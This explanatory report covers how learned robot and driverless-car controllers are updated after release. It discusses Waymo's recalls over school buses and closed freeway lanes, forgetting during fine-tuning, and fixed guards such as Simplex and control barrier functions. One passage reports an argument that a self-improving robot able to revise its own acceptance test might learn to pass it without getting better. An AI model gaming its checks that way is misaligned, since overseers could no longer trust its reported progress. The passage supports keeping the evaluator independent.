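# Updating learned AI controllers after release, and limits on what an update may change

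## What a learned controller is and how it gets updated after release

A learned controller is a trained model whose output commands a physical machine, such as a robot arm, drone or driverless car, many times a second. Its actions depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and engineers can rarely work out rules from those numbers as they can from conventional code. An update is any change after release to a controller's weights, parts, settings or permitted uses. Makers send updates to repair defects, owners change machines to suit new jobs, and some controllers keep adjusting their own weights while they work. The tests behind a machine's approval covered the version that existed at the time, so their results may not apply after an update. An update limit is a rule or mechanism that restricts what an update can change, so that at least some of the earlier test evidence remains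 valid.

### The control loop

A controller works in a loop. Sensors measure the machine and its surroundings, the model computes a command from the measurements, the motors carry it out, and the sensors measure again. If *o* is what the sensors report at one moment, *a* is the command and θ is the model's weights, then *a* = π(*o*; θ), where π is the model, which roboticists call the policy. Each command changes the world a little, and the next *o* reflects that change.

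Training sets the parameters θ. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes two main training methods. In imitation learning, the model learns to reproduce the actions of a person who operated the robot. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions and receives a score for the outcome. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new data. Once training stops, θ normally stays fixed, and the commands change only because the observations do. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes execution from training for this reason.

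A controller's last command helps produce its next input, so an error can affect later steps, whereas an image classifier's error on one photograph doesn't affect the next. Luo and colleagues give the standard example from imitation learning, in which a gripper drifts slightly off its object into a position that no demonstration covers, and the policy may then have no good action to take.

Suppose, for illustration, that every cycle adds 1 mm of new error to the gripper's position. If the controller also removes half of the existing error each cycle, the total settles at 2 mm. If it removes none, the total reaches 20 mm after twenty cycles. If the existing error instead grows by a tenth each cycle, the total reaches 57 mm after twenty cycles, which take one second at twenty cycles a second. The new error added per cycle is the same in all three cases, so an update could leave that unchanged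 and still ruin the grasp. An engineer who compared the old and new versions one command at a time, on recorded images, might never notice. Many recent policies also output a short run of actions at once, called an action chunk, so a mistake can continue for several steps before a new observation corrects it.

### A warehouse arm

For example, a robot arm in a warehouse might lift parcels out of a bin and lay them on a conveyor belt. Its planner is a large model that reads images and text, splits the job into steps and calls a skill for each step. The grasping skill is the learned controller. Twenty times a second, it takes in the camera image, the joint angles and the planner's instruction, and outputs a small movement of the hand and gripper. A speed cap between the skill and the motors, written in a few lines of conventional code, scales down any command faster than half a metre a second.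 The cap is a very simple example of a guard, which is a fixed checker between controller and motors that alters, blocks or overrides unsafe commands.

*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the planner for robot arms. The model writes short programs that call scripted motions and a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

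### The kinds of update

| Update | On the warehouse arm | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| New release, sent over the air | The maker sends every arm a new software version overnight | Sometimes |
| Learning on the machine | The grasping skill adapts to a loosening wrist joint during the shift | Yes, often only a small share of them |
| Fine-tuning by the customer | The warehouse trains the skill on 80 demonstrations with its own parcels | Yes |
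| Swapping one skill | An engineer installs a new grasping skill under the old planner | Only in the new skill, if it is a learned one |
| Changing prompts, memory, maps or operating domain | The owner permits glassware, or rewrites the planner's instructions | No |

The most familiar releases are over-the-air ones, which reach a machine through its wireless connection. According to Jalopnik's *Automakers Are Changing How They Roll Out Over-The-Air Updates* (2026), carmakers had more than 450 million connected vehicles on the road at the end of 2025 and can handle about 70% of software-related recalls this way, without a visit to a service centre.

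Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, released new software in June 2026, after seven of its cars drove between cones on 18 May into San Francisco Bay Area freeway lanes where construction was under way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, the company began updating the 3,871 recalled cars on 16 June and finished by 29 June. The new software recognises construction zones better, ranks them above other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Either retraining or new conventional code could have produced all of these changes, and Waymo does not specify which in the filing. Tesla's version 15, early builds of which already run on its Robotaxi fleet, must have new weights, because the new design has roughly ten times as many parameters as earlier ones, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi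 will be a 24/7 service* (2026).

Learning on the machine has been rarer. Developers usually freeze a policy after training it in simulation, because reinforcement learning is unstable and has to try potentially unsafe actions on the real robot (Josifovski, Gu and colleagues, 2025, *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*). *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns without rewards. It uses the robot's own position sensors to measure how far a movement fell short of the command or exceeded it, then adds the shortfall to the command or subtracts the excess to get a training target. If the command was 10 mm and the hand moved 8 mm, the target becomes 12 mm. Training changes only small add-on matrices, which a penalty pulls back towards their starting values, while the original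 weights stay frozen.

With one of the two base models that Lee and colleagues tried, their learned correction raised average success over four tasks from 43% to 76% on a new arm and from 43% to 74% on an arm with a year's use. In simulation, subtracting the last measured error from the next commands, with no learning, gave 23.6% success, compared with 41.7% for the unmodified policy. So the learned correction is more than a fixed offset, which also makes it harder to inspect. The researchers caution that better task success does not guarantee safety.

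Such learning can be quick. *Stable and Efficient Real-World Online VLA Post-Training via Asynchronous Replay-Anchored Policy Improvement* (2026) reports a robot that, within 30 minutes, reached 100% success at plugging in a charger and held that rate for the rest of its training. An inspector who examined the robot at the start would have seen a different controller from the one running half an hour later.

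Customers can also do the training themselves. Google DeepMind (2025) offered selected testers a toolkit for adapting its Gemini Robotics On-Device model to new tasks with as few as 50 to 100 demonstrations. Its successor learns faster on robots that were not in its main training. On one such robot, a Dexmate, it succeeded 75.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for the first model, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026). Google DeepMind tested the successor mainly on standing two-armed robots. A customer who fine-tunes it runs weights that differ from those tested, possibly on a different type of robot.

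Swapping one skill means replacing a module, a part of the controller that an engineer can exchange on its own, without changing the planner. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* presents a planner designed for this, which hands motor execution to whichever VLA it is given. Zhang and colleagues tested a swap on a physical arm that had to move a pot's lid to a towel and its contents to a plate. After 30 attempts, their system fine-tuned a new version of the VLA on its own successful movements, tried it for 10 attempts with the old version in reserve, and adopted it. In 20 new tests, the arm succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 35% for the same set-up with the old VLA. On another task, the researchers forced the system to adopt a new version without the trial period, and it succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 40% for the original. This is a regression, meaning that the new version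 does worse at something the old version did properly. Twenty tests is a small sample, but a drop by half is still hard to dismiss.

The last kind of update leaves the weights unchanged. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, divide a robot's software into the weights and a "harness", which is everything else, including prompts, memory, skills and controller code. In the simulated tasks of Zhang and colleagues, the VLA alone succeeded in about 28% of tests. With the same weights and a harness that included a planner, scripted motions and a written memory of past attempts, it succeeded in 64.8%. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review, lists prompt learning among the ways to specialise a robot on site without changing its weights.

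An update can also change a system's maps or its operating domain, which is the set of places, speeds, weather and tasks in which it has approval to work. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected floodwater on a 40 mph road and slowed down, but still drove in. The water swept it into a creek, as ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis* reported. That same day Waymo changed its maps and weather controls to keep its cars off faster roads when flood risk was high. The company called this an interim remedy in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and was still working on the final one. The change affected how all 3,791 cars in the fleet behaved, though it may not have made the driving model any better at judging water.

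### Why owners and makers update

Defects are the most visible reason to update a controller, but a defect does not always reveal its cause. The warehouse arm might start to miss parcels, for example. Gao and colleagues point out that a missed grasp may result from a stale position estimate, an unsuitable grasp or a late command. Luo and colleagues consider where to repair the same failure. An expert's corrections could be used to retrain the policy, for instance, or the robot could save a recovery routine and call it next time. Only the first repair changes weights, so two arms with the same fault may need quite different checks.

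Hardware changes as well. Gripper pads wear down, joints loosen, and a warehouse may fit a new gripper. Luo and colleagues warn that an earlier fix can stop working after such changes. Lee and colleagues measured a gap of 32.9% between commanded and actual movement even on their new arm, compared with 35.0% on the year-old one, so a policy may need adjusting to the particular robot it runs on from the first day.

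A third reason to update a controller is that it starts operating in new places. Waymo began driverless freeway service in California in November 2025 and expanded its service area there in August 2026, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Freeway service meant the cars had to handle construction zones there, and the June release did not solve that problem. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways after three of them entered another closure, on US Route 101, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

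Makers also have to fix security holes. A machine that accepts software over a network can be attacked over it, and its maker cannot leave a known hole open until the next scheduled approval. A security patch can affect the control loop even if it doesn't change the controller. If a patched camera driver delivers each image 50 milliseconds later than before, a hand moving at half a metre a second will have travelled another 25 mm by the time the model computes its command.

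### What a limit can bind

Updates can be limited in four ways. A limit on actions checks or trims the controller's commands, whatever model produced them, as the speed cap does. A limit on weights freezes most of them or bounds how far training may change them. A limit on parts lets an engineer replace one module but keeps the other modules and the interface the same. The interface is the fixed list of inputs a module may read and outputs it may send. A limit on the release procedure sets which tests a new version must pass, which machines get it first and how to return to the old version.

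One machine can have several of these limits. In *Rho* (2026), which presents a VLA built for quick adaptation, learning on the machine changes only a small internal network that picks the starting point from which the frozen model generates each movement. The robot's own controller still enforces limits on joints and workspace. Both kinds of limit are useful because freezing the weights does not keep a hand inside its workspace, and the controller's limits do not stop an arm from getting worse at grasping.

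Auditability means that an outsider, such as a regulator, an insurer or a customer's safety engineer, can establish what changed and with what effect. Establishing what changed is difficult from outside the company. Waymo owns its fleet, so it could use its own information about each car's software to identify the cars covered by its June recall. A reader of the filing can learn the dates, the number of cars and the intended behaviour, but not whether any weights changed.

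Checking whether an update improved a controller requires an evaluator that the update cannot influence. Zhou and colleagues argue that a robot which can revise its own acceptance test might learn to pass the test without getting better. They therefore place the evaluator outside the system, with tasks that the improvement procedure cannot read, train on or modify. Driving on public roads also provides outside evidence, but more slowly. Late in 2025 Waymo rolled out an update to stop its cars passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after the company said the fix was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, and in November 2026 federal investigators opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed.

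## How an update can change behaviour nobody meant to change

An update has a side effect when it changes behaviour that its makers did not mean to change. Some side effects are harmless, and others are regressions, such as the halved success rate after Zhang and colleagues forced a new version onto a robot arm. Outsiders can rarely trace a regression in a commercial product, but Waymo has reported one to NHTSA in enough detail to follow it from the release that introduced it to the repair.

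The reports exist because of US recall law. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that a maker that finds a safety defect must notify the regulator and the owners even if it has already repaired every car. A recall of driverless taxis can therefore concern software that no car still runs. In November 2024 Waymo released a correction for cars that had been hitting gates and chains. It finished installing the correction in December and issued the recall of 1,212 cars in May 2025. KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* reports 16 collisions, none with injuries, and lists two recalls from 2024, one of them over software that could wrongly predict how a towed vehicle would move.

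### The school-bus recall

Drivers in Texas must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on while the lights were flashing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to two parts of its software.

Waymo already had a feature to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. If the software concluded that a car was blocking one, it moved the car on. The driverless release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, left this feature unchanged but changed how the software predicted what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes concluded that a car waiting at a school bus was in the way, and the old feature then made the car proceed.

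Let *p*(*o*) be the software's prediction from sensor data *o*, and let *g* be the feature that turns the prediction into a command. The car's behaviour is *g*(*p*(*o*)). The August release replaced *p* with a new method, *p*′, and left *g* unchanged. Behaviour changed wherever *g*(*p*′(*o*)) differed from *g*(*p*(*o*)), and an engineer who reviewed only the changed code would not have seen *g*.

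Suppose that *g* moves the car whenever the predicted chance that a bus is trying to pull out exceeds 50%. For a bus that is loading children, the old method gives 30% and the new one 60%, so the update makes the car drive on. The new method could still be more accurate overall. If it were right in 97 scenes out of 100 and the old one in 95, the update would score higher on a test of prediction accuracy even if all three of the new method's errors involved school buses.

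As with the June 2026 recall, Waymo does not say in the filing whether the changed part was a learned model, and it left the form's field for the cause blank. The recall is good evidence that updating one part can change what an untouched part does, but much weaker evidence that retraining can have this effect.

The first known case came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo's monitoring detected this, but the company only later connected it with the fault. In October its engineers investigated why cars were passing buses more often, found the interaction and wrote a correction. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to release it as a hotfix, a repair issued outside the normal schedule. Waymo validated the hotfix and installed it in stages on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17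 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case.

Waymo's Safety Board then looked at how often human drivers pass school buses improperly, and decided on 2 December to issue a recall. The company filed the recall on 10 December. It reported that it had linked the fault to 12 citations, dated between 25 September and 14 November, and to no collisions.

The fault was rare for the distance driven. Waymo's cars were covering about 2 million miles a week, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Twelve citations in seven weeks is about one for every 1.2 million miles, although there were probably more violations than citations. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that the cars meet thousands of school buses every week, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*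 (2026). If a fault appears once in 1,000 encounters with school buses, a tester needs about 3,000 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing it once, which makes it hard to find before release.

### After the remedy

The incidents continued after November. NPR reported that Austin's school district had documented 19 by early December, including one with a student still in the road. By late January the count was 23, and a district spokesperson told Blad that violations had continued after the software update. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. Both districts asked Waymo to stay off the roads while pupils travelled to and from school.

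NHTSA had been looking into the problem since October 2025. According to its letter to Waymo, the first inquiry followed a media report of a car that came out of a side street and passed a stopped bus. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a second inquiry, recall query RQ26006, to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. According to NHTSA, most of the incidents reported during the first inquiry happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the remedy. The query covers 2,895 cars, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

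That majority shows that Waymo's cars went on passing school buses after the remedy. It is weaker evidence about whether the remedy corrected the fault that Waymo had found, because the two periods differ in length. The faulty release was widespread for about two months before the remedy, while almost a year passed between the remedy and the query. If there had been 20 incidents in the two months before the remedy and 30 in the twelve months after it, most would have come after the remedy, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to 2.5.

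Waymo told Reuters that it has had no citations since March 2026 and offered this as a sign of improvement. It may be one, though schools are closed for part of that time. But if the incidents stopped when the citations did, the later incidents all happened within about four months, and the rate in the example above would have fallen only from 10 a month to 7.5. Judging the remedy requires the date of each incident and the number of buses the cars met. NHTSA gave neither when it opened the query.

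It also requires knowing the cause of each incident, because some later violations may have had nothing to do with the August release. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes one in its preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin met an oncoming school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then asked a remote assistant, a person who advises the company's cars from a distance, whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

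Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved. Nobody was hurt. The November update was meant to stop cars from moving off because their software had concluded that they were blocking a bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of this incident, but by its account that was not why the car moved. The human assistant made the mistake, but Waymo's engineers could still have guarded against it in software, for instance by making the car wait for as long as it could see an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant answered.

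### Closed freeway lanes

The school-bus recall covers only the software between the releases of 20 August and 5 November 2025. The June 2026 recall over construction zones covers all software from March 2022 to 19 May 2026, and Waymo does not blame any particular release. The problem more likely began with a change in the operating domain. Driverless freeway service began in November 2025, and the cars then met a kind of closure that they had not had to handle without a driver before. This is hardly a regression by the definition above, since no earlier version handled driverless freeway closures properly.

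The first six entries were in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones, according to Waymo's filing with NHTSA. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to make the cars more aware of closures. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area, bringing the total to 13, and Waymo imposed a second restriction. Police chased one car that month, and a passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that it had sped up among construction signs and flashing lights.

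Waymo said the May entries may have happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second explanation resembles the school-bus fault, because in both cases the software put a reasonable aim (keeping clear of a hazard, getting out of a bus's way) ahead of a more important one. Such errors are hard to repair because giving one aim more weight gives the others less, so an engineer has to recheck every situation in which they compete.

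The June remedy therefore included other changes besides better recognition and new priorities. Waymo improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles when they might be in a construction zone, took further steps to keep them away from planned closures, and let remote assistants do more if a car entered one. It began returning cars to the freeways on 25 June, four days before the last of them had the new software. Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* dates the gradual return to late July.

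The entries resumed in the autumn. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reports eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. They included the three cars that entered the closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, which Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy* dates to 5 November. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get round highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic. Waymo narrowed the cars' operating domain on 6 November to reduce their exposure to freeway closures. Three days later, three more cars drove into closed lanes, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026), bringing the total since the start of October to 11.

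California imposed its freeway ban of 11 November by changing Waymo's operating permit, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The Department of Motor Vehicles described the cars as "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the November incidents came after an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective actions. CBS News reported that the ban stays until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo then took its cars off freeways in its other markets, though it continues to test there with a specialist behind the wheel.

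On 19 November Waymo filed recall 26E086 over the closed lanes. It covers 4,488 cars, the whole driverless fleet according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo is still developing the remedy, and its cars are staying off freeways until it is ready. It had responded to the flooded road in San Antonio in the same way, by changing where the cars could go before it changed how they drove. Such a limit does not depend on the software's judgement of cones or water, but it has to cover the right roads. The narrower operating domain of 6 November still let cars reach some closures, which the complete ban on freeways prevents.

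The June software may have been better than what it replaced, despite the 11 autumn entries. Waymo extended its freeway service to Miami in May and to Austin in September, so its cars may have met more closures than they did in spring, but the company has not published the number. The entries do show that the remedy left much of the problem in place. Phil Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, blames Waymo's move to "end-to-end" driving, in which a model learns from examples instead of following engineers' rules. According to Clubic's account of his interview with The Verge, he thinks such a model can mishandle a familiar object in an unusual setting, such as a gap between two cones. That fits what the cars did, but it is an outsider's inference, because Waymo did not say in its June filing which part of the software was learned.

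A second recall that day, 26E087, concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. On 8 May 2026 a Waymo car correctly stopped at an intersection on an officer's signal. The Straits Times reported that something then briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. The defect, according to Reuters' *Waymo procède au rappel de plus de 4 000 véhicules*, is that a car might not stay stopped after obeying such a signal. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall. A test that checked only whether the car stopped would have passed this car, as well as the cars in many of the school-bus cases.

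### Waymo's account and its crash record

In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, a Waymo spokesperson called the two November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". The company reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane entries and points to its good overall crash record.

Over 68.6 million miles in Phoenix up to December 2025, Waymo's cars had 0.58 crashes with injuries per million miles, about 70% fewer than the 1.98 for an average human driver, according to company figures in the news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the rates were 0.01 for Waymo and 0.10 for human drivers. Waymo calculated the human benchmark itself, but NPR reported that analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI also support the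 company's claim that its cars are safer than human drivers.

Crashes involving driverless cars in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, with 186 more by early October 2026, according to the L.A. Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). Most of the increase may reflect a larger fleet. More than 80% of the 2026 crashes caused no apparent injury, and in 82 of them the Waymo car was standing still. The newspaper later found, in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, that the crash rate per million miles is falling. Experts told the L.A. Times that the record is still hard to judge because the data come from limited operating conditions.

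NHTSA is also investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that its model predicts an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, Blad reported. Neither Waymo nor NHTSA has linked the crash to an update.

A low crash rate is evidence that the cars are safe overall, but it cannot rule out a regression in a rare situation, because a car can illegally pass a school bus or drive through a construction zone without hitting anything. According to the same news report, the crash data contain no incident in Phoenix related to freeway construction, but Waymo's recall filing lists six entries into Phoenix construction zones in April. The federal reports count crashes, so anyone who judged the update by them would have missed these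 entries.

### Forgetting

The school-bus fault needed two parts of the software, one changed and one not, but a single trained model can regress on its own. When an engineer trains it on a new task, it may lose some of its ability at old ones, which researchers call forgetting. The same weights produce the command for every object and every instruction, so a change that suits a new parcel can alter the grip on all the others.

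Fine-tuning changes the weights in small steps, each of which is

θ ← θ − η∇*L*_new(θ)

Here *L*_new is the model's error on the new examples, ∇*L*_new is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The formula does not include the error on the old tasks, so unless the engineer adds something to represent them, nothing in the training opposes a step that makes the model worse at them.

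Suppose the warehouse arm's grasping skill had only two weights. It sets the grip force, in newtons, to *w*₁ × mass + *w*₂ × slipperiness, where slipperiness is 1 for plastic wrapping and 0 for cardboard. The skill has learned *w*₁ = 10 and *w*₂ = 0 from cardboard boxes, so it grips a 1 kg box with 10 newtons, which is the right force. When the warehouse starts handling 1 kg parcels wrapped in plastic, which need 16 newtons, the skill still applies 10 and they slip.

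The warehouse fine-tunes the skill on the new parcels alone. Each step raises both weights equally, because mass and slipperiness are both 1 for these parcels. Training ends at *w*₁ = 13 and *w*₂ = 3, which gives the new parcels exactly the 16 newtons they need. But a cardboard box now gets 13 newtons, 30% more than it should, even though the new training included no cardboard boxes. Training on a mixture of old and new parcels would have led to weights of 10 and 6, which suit both kinds, because the cardboard boxes need *w*₁ to be 10.

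The harm to the old task also grows faster than the change in the weights. Halfway through this training, the force on a cardboard box is wrong by 1.5 newtons, and at the end by 3. The squared error, which this kind of training usually minimises, goes from 2.25 to 9, so doubling the change in the weights quadruples the harm. More generally, if the model starts at a point where its old error is as low as it can be, a small change Δθ raises that error by about ½Δθᵀ*H*Δθ, where *H* is a matrix describing how steeply the old error rises in each direction. Changes in some directions don't raise the old error at all. In the example, the warehouse could have raised *w*₂ by any amount without affecting any cardboard box, whereas every change to *w*₁ affected all of them.

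A real robot model has far too many weights for anyone to spot forgetting by inspecting them, so it has to be measured by running the old and new versions on the old tasks, under the same conditions, and comparing their success rates. Zhang and colleagues compared their versions only on the task at hand, so their test does not show whether the new one got worse at other tasks. A warehouse that fine-tunes the arm on its own parcels and then tests it only on those parcels has the same gap in its evidence.

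## Limiting actions with a fixed guard

Comparing versions can't rule out every regression, because nobody can list all the old tasks in advance. A guard stays the same across updates and checks every command, so the controller may change freely. The speed cap, for instance, still applies no matter how the warehouse retrains its grasping skill. Guards are older than today's learned controllers, and one of the best-known designs came out of an effort to make updates safe.

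### The Simplex architecture

In the 1990s the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, developed the Simplex architecture so that factories and armed forces could replace control software while it was running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) illustrates the need with an anecdote about a factory that never adopted a better production process. The technician who wrote the factory's control code had left. The last attempt to change the code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars, and the line manager did not want to try again.

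Safety-critical systems of the time usually ran copies of the same software on several computers and followed the majority. This protects against a broken computer but not against software bugs, which all the copies share. If engineers update only one computer out of three, the other two outvote it and the update has no effect. If they update two and the new version has a bug, the whole system fails. Sha and colleagues called this the upgrade paradox. Simplex avoids it by letting the new controller send quite different commands from the old one, as long as the machine stays within stated limits.

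The design pairs a new controller, which performs better but which nobody has proved safe, with a backup controller simple enough for engineers to analyse thoroughly. A switching rule gives control to the backup before the new controller can put the machine in a state from which the backup cannot recover it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup need not be able to do the new controller's job. On the warehouse arm, it could stop the arm and keep hold of the parcel. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies the method to deep learning, engineers have to design a new switching rule for each system.

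During an update, the new controller first receives live sensor data and computes commands that the system monitors but doesn't use. Once its output has settled, the system turns the old controller off and the new one on. From then on, the new controller can reach the rest of the system only through a trusted safety unit. It normally runs in its own area of memory, so it can't overwrite the safety unit. Engineers can also give the safety unit priority on the processor, so that a new controller stuck in a loop can't use up the computing time the safety unit needs.

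Sha and colleagues demonstrated the method on a personal computer that balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless something keeps moving its base. Audience members edited the control software while it ran and could insert any bug they liked. Their changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the method to a machine that deposits thin films on computer chips.

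The pendulum is an easy case, because a few numbers describe its state and engineers can work out which states the backup can still catch the rod from. They call this set of states the backup's region of attraction. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) explains that the switch can come too late if the estimate of this region is too large, and that the backup takes over from a controller that was doing no harm if the estimate is too small. A good estimate is much harder to get for a robot arm with many joints.

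### Safety filters

Simplex replaces one controller with another, while a safety filter keeps the learned controller in charge and corrects its commands as little as possible. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the theory of a widely used kind. Engineers choose a function *h* of the machine's state *x* that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. As the machine moves, *h* changes at a rate *ḣ*, which depends on the command *u*. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

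*ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −α(*h*(*x*))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from danger *h* is large, so it may fall quickly. Close to danger it may fall only slowly, and at *h* = 0 it may not fall at all. If the learned controller proposes the command *a*, the filter sends the motors the command *u* that satisfies the condition with the smallest value of ‖*u* − *a*‖². When *a* already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it alone.

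Suppose a hand moves towards a wall at exactly the commanded speed *u*. Let *h* be the distance *d* to the wall, and let α(*h*) = 2*h*. The distance shrinks at the rate *u*, so the condition becomes *u* ≤ 2*d*. The hand may approach at up to 1 m/s from half a metre away, but at only 0.2 m/s from 10 cm. If the learned controller outputs 0.8 m/s when the hand is 0.3 m from the wall, the filter reduces this to 0.6 m/s.

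Ames and colleagues give the theorem behind this. It assumes that every state has some command satisfying the condition, and that *h* and the commands meet technical conditions on how smoothly they vary. Under these assumptions, a machine that starts in the safe set stays there as long as the controller's commands always satisfy the condition. If noise pushes the machine slightly outside, commands that satisfy the condition bring it back. The theorem doesn't depend on how the controller computes its commands, so it applies both before and after an update to the weights.

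Finding an *h* for which a suitable command always exists is difficult. Distance worked in the example only because the hand could change speed instantly. A real arm has momentum, so it can be far from a wall and already unable to stop before hitting it. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action that breaks no rule now can make a later failure unavoidable. The function therefore has to account for what the machine can still do.

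### How an update can make an unchanged guard wrong

Take a larger arm, without the warehouse arm's speed cap, that moves towards a wall at 2 m/s and is 0.6 m away from it. It can brake at 4 m/s². A machine with speed *v* and braking rate *b* needs a distance of *v*²/2*b* to stop, which here is 0.5 m. A sensible choice is therefore

*h* = *d* − *v*²/2*b*

With these numbers *h* is 0.1 m, so the arm is safe. If the command *a* is an acceleration towards the wall, then *ḣ* = −*v*(1 + *a*/*b*). At *h* = 0 the filter's condition requires *ḣ* ≥ 0, which means *a* ≤ −*b*. The guard therefore requires full braking at the last moment when full braking is still enough to stop the arm in time.

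Suppose the maker now sends an updated skill that lifts heavier loads, and the arm and its load weigh 40 kg instead of 30 kg. The same braking force of 120 newtons slows them at 3 m/s² instead of 4, so the arm needs 0.67 m to stop, but the wall is only 0.6 m away. The true value of *h* is about −0.07 m, but the guard still uses *b* = 4 and computes +0.1 m. Even if the arm braked fully from this moment, it would hit the wall at 0.63 m/s. If it began full braking only at 0.5 m, where the guard requires it, it would hit the wall at 1 m/s.

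The guard's code is identical to the version that passed its tests, but the update changed a fact about the machine that the guard depended on.

A maker can protect against this by assuming weaker braking. A guard designed for braking at 2 m/s² requires 1 m of stopping distance, which is enough for the heavy load but also interrupts a lightly loaded arm that could have stopped in half that distance. Lower speed also helps. At 0.5 m/s, the same loss of braking lengthens the stopping distance from 3.1 cm to 4.2 cm, and a few centimetres of clearance would cover the difference. This is a good argument for simple speed caps, which make the guard's other assumptions matter less.

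### A guard that stopped the robot

A guard can also fail by blocking harmless commands. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) report this problem in their own guard, which they call a shield, in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*. They tested it on six simulated robot tasks, including stacking and putting a peg in a hole with two arms.

The shield applied four checks to each command. Three of them capped the speed, blocked outward movement near the edge of the workspace and kept the hand out of a forbidden zone. The fourth was labelled a force limit in the settings file, but it was a second speed limit and used no force measurements. The researchers ran 50 attempts per task with the shield on and 50 with it off, while a script injected commands that were too fast, headed for the nearest boundary or pushed downwards.

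On the five one-armed tasks, the shield reduced violations by 98.2% to 100% and took less than 0.03 milliseconds per command, but the robots completed none of the tasks with it on. The forbidden zone was a small square in the middle of the workspace, which the software enlarged by 8 cm on every side. The hand had to pass through this enlarged zone to do its work. Whenever the hand was inside, the shield replaced the entire command with zeros, including the part for the gripper. It zeroed 75% to 100% of commands, depending on the task, so the robots broke few rules because they hardly moved.

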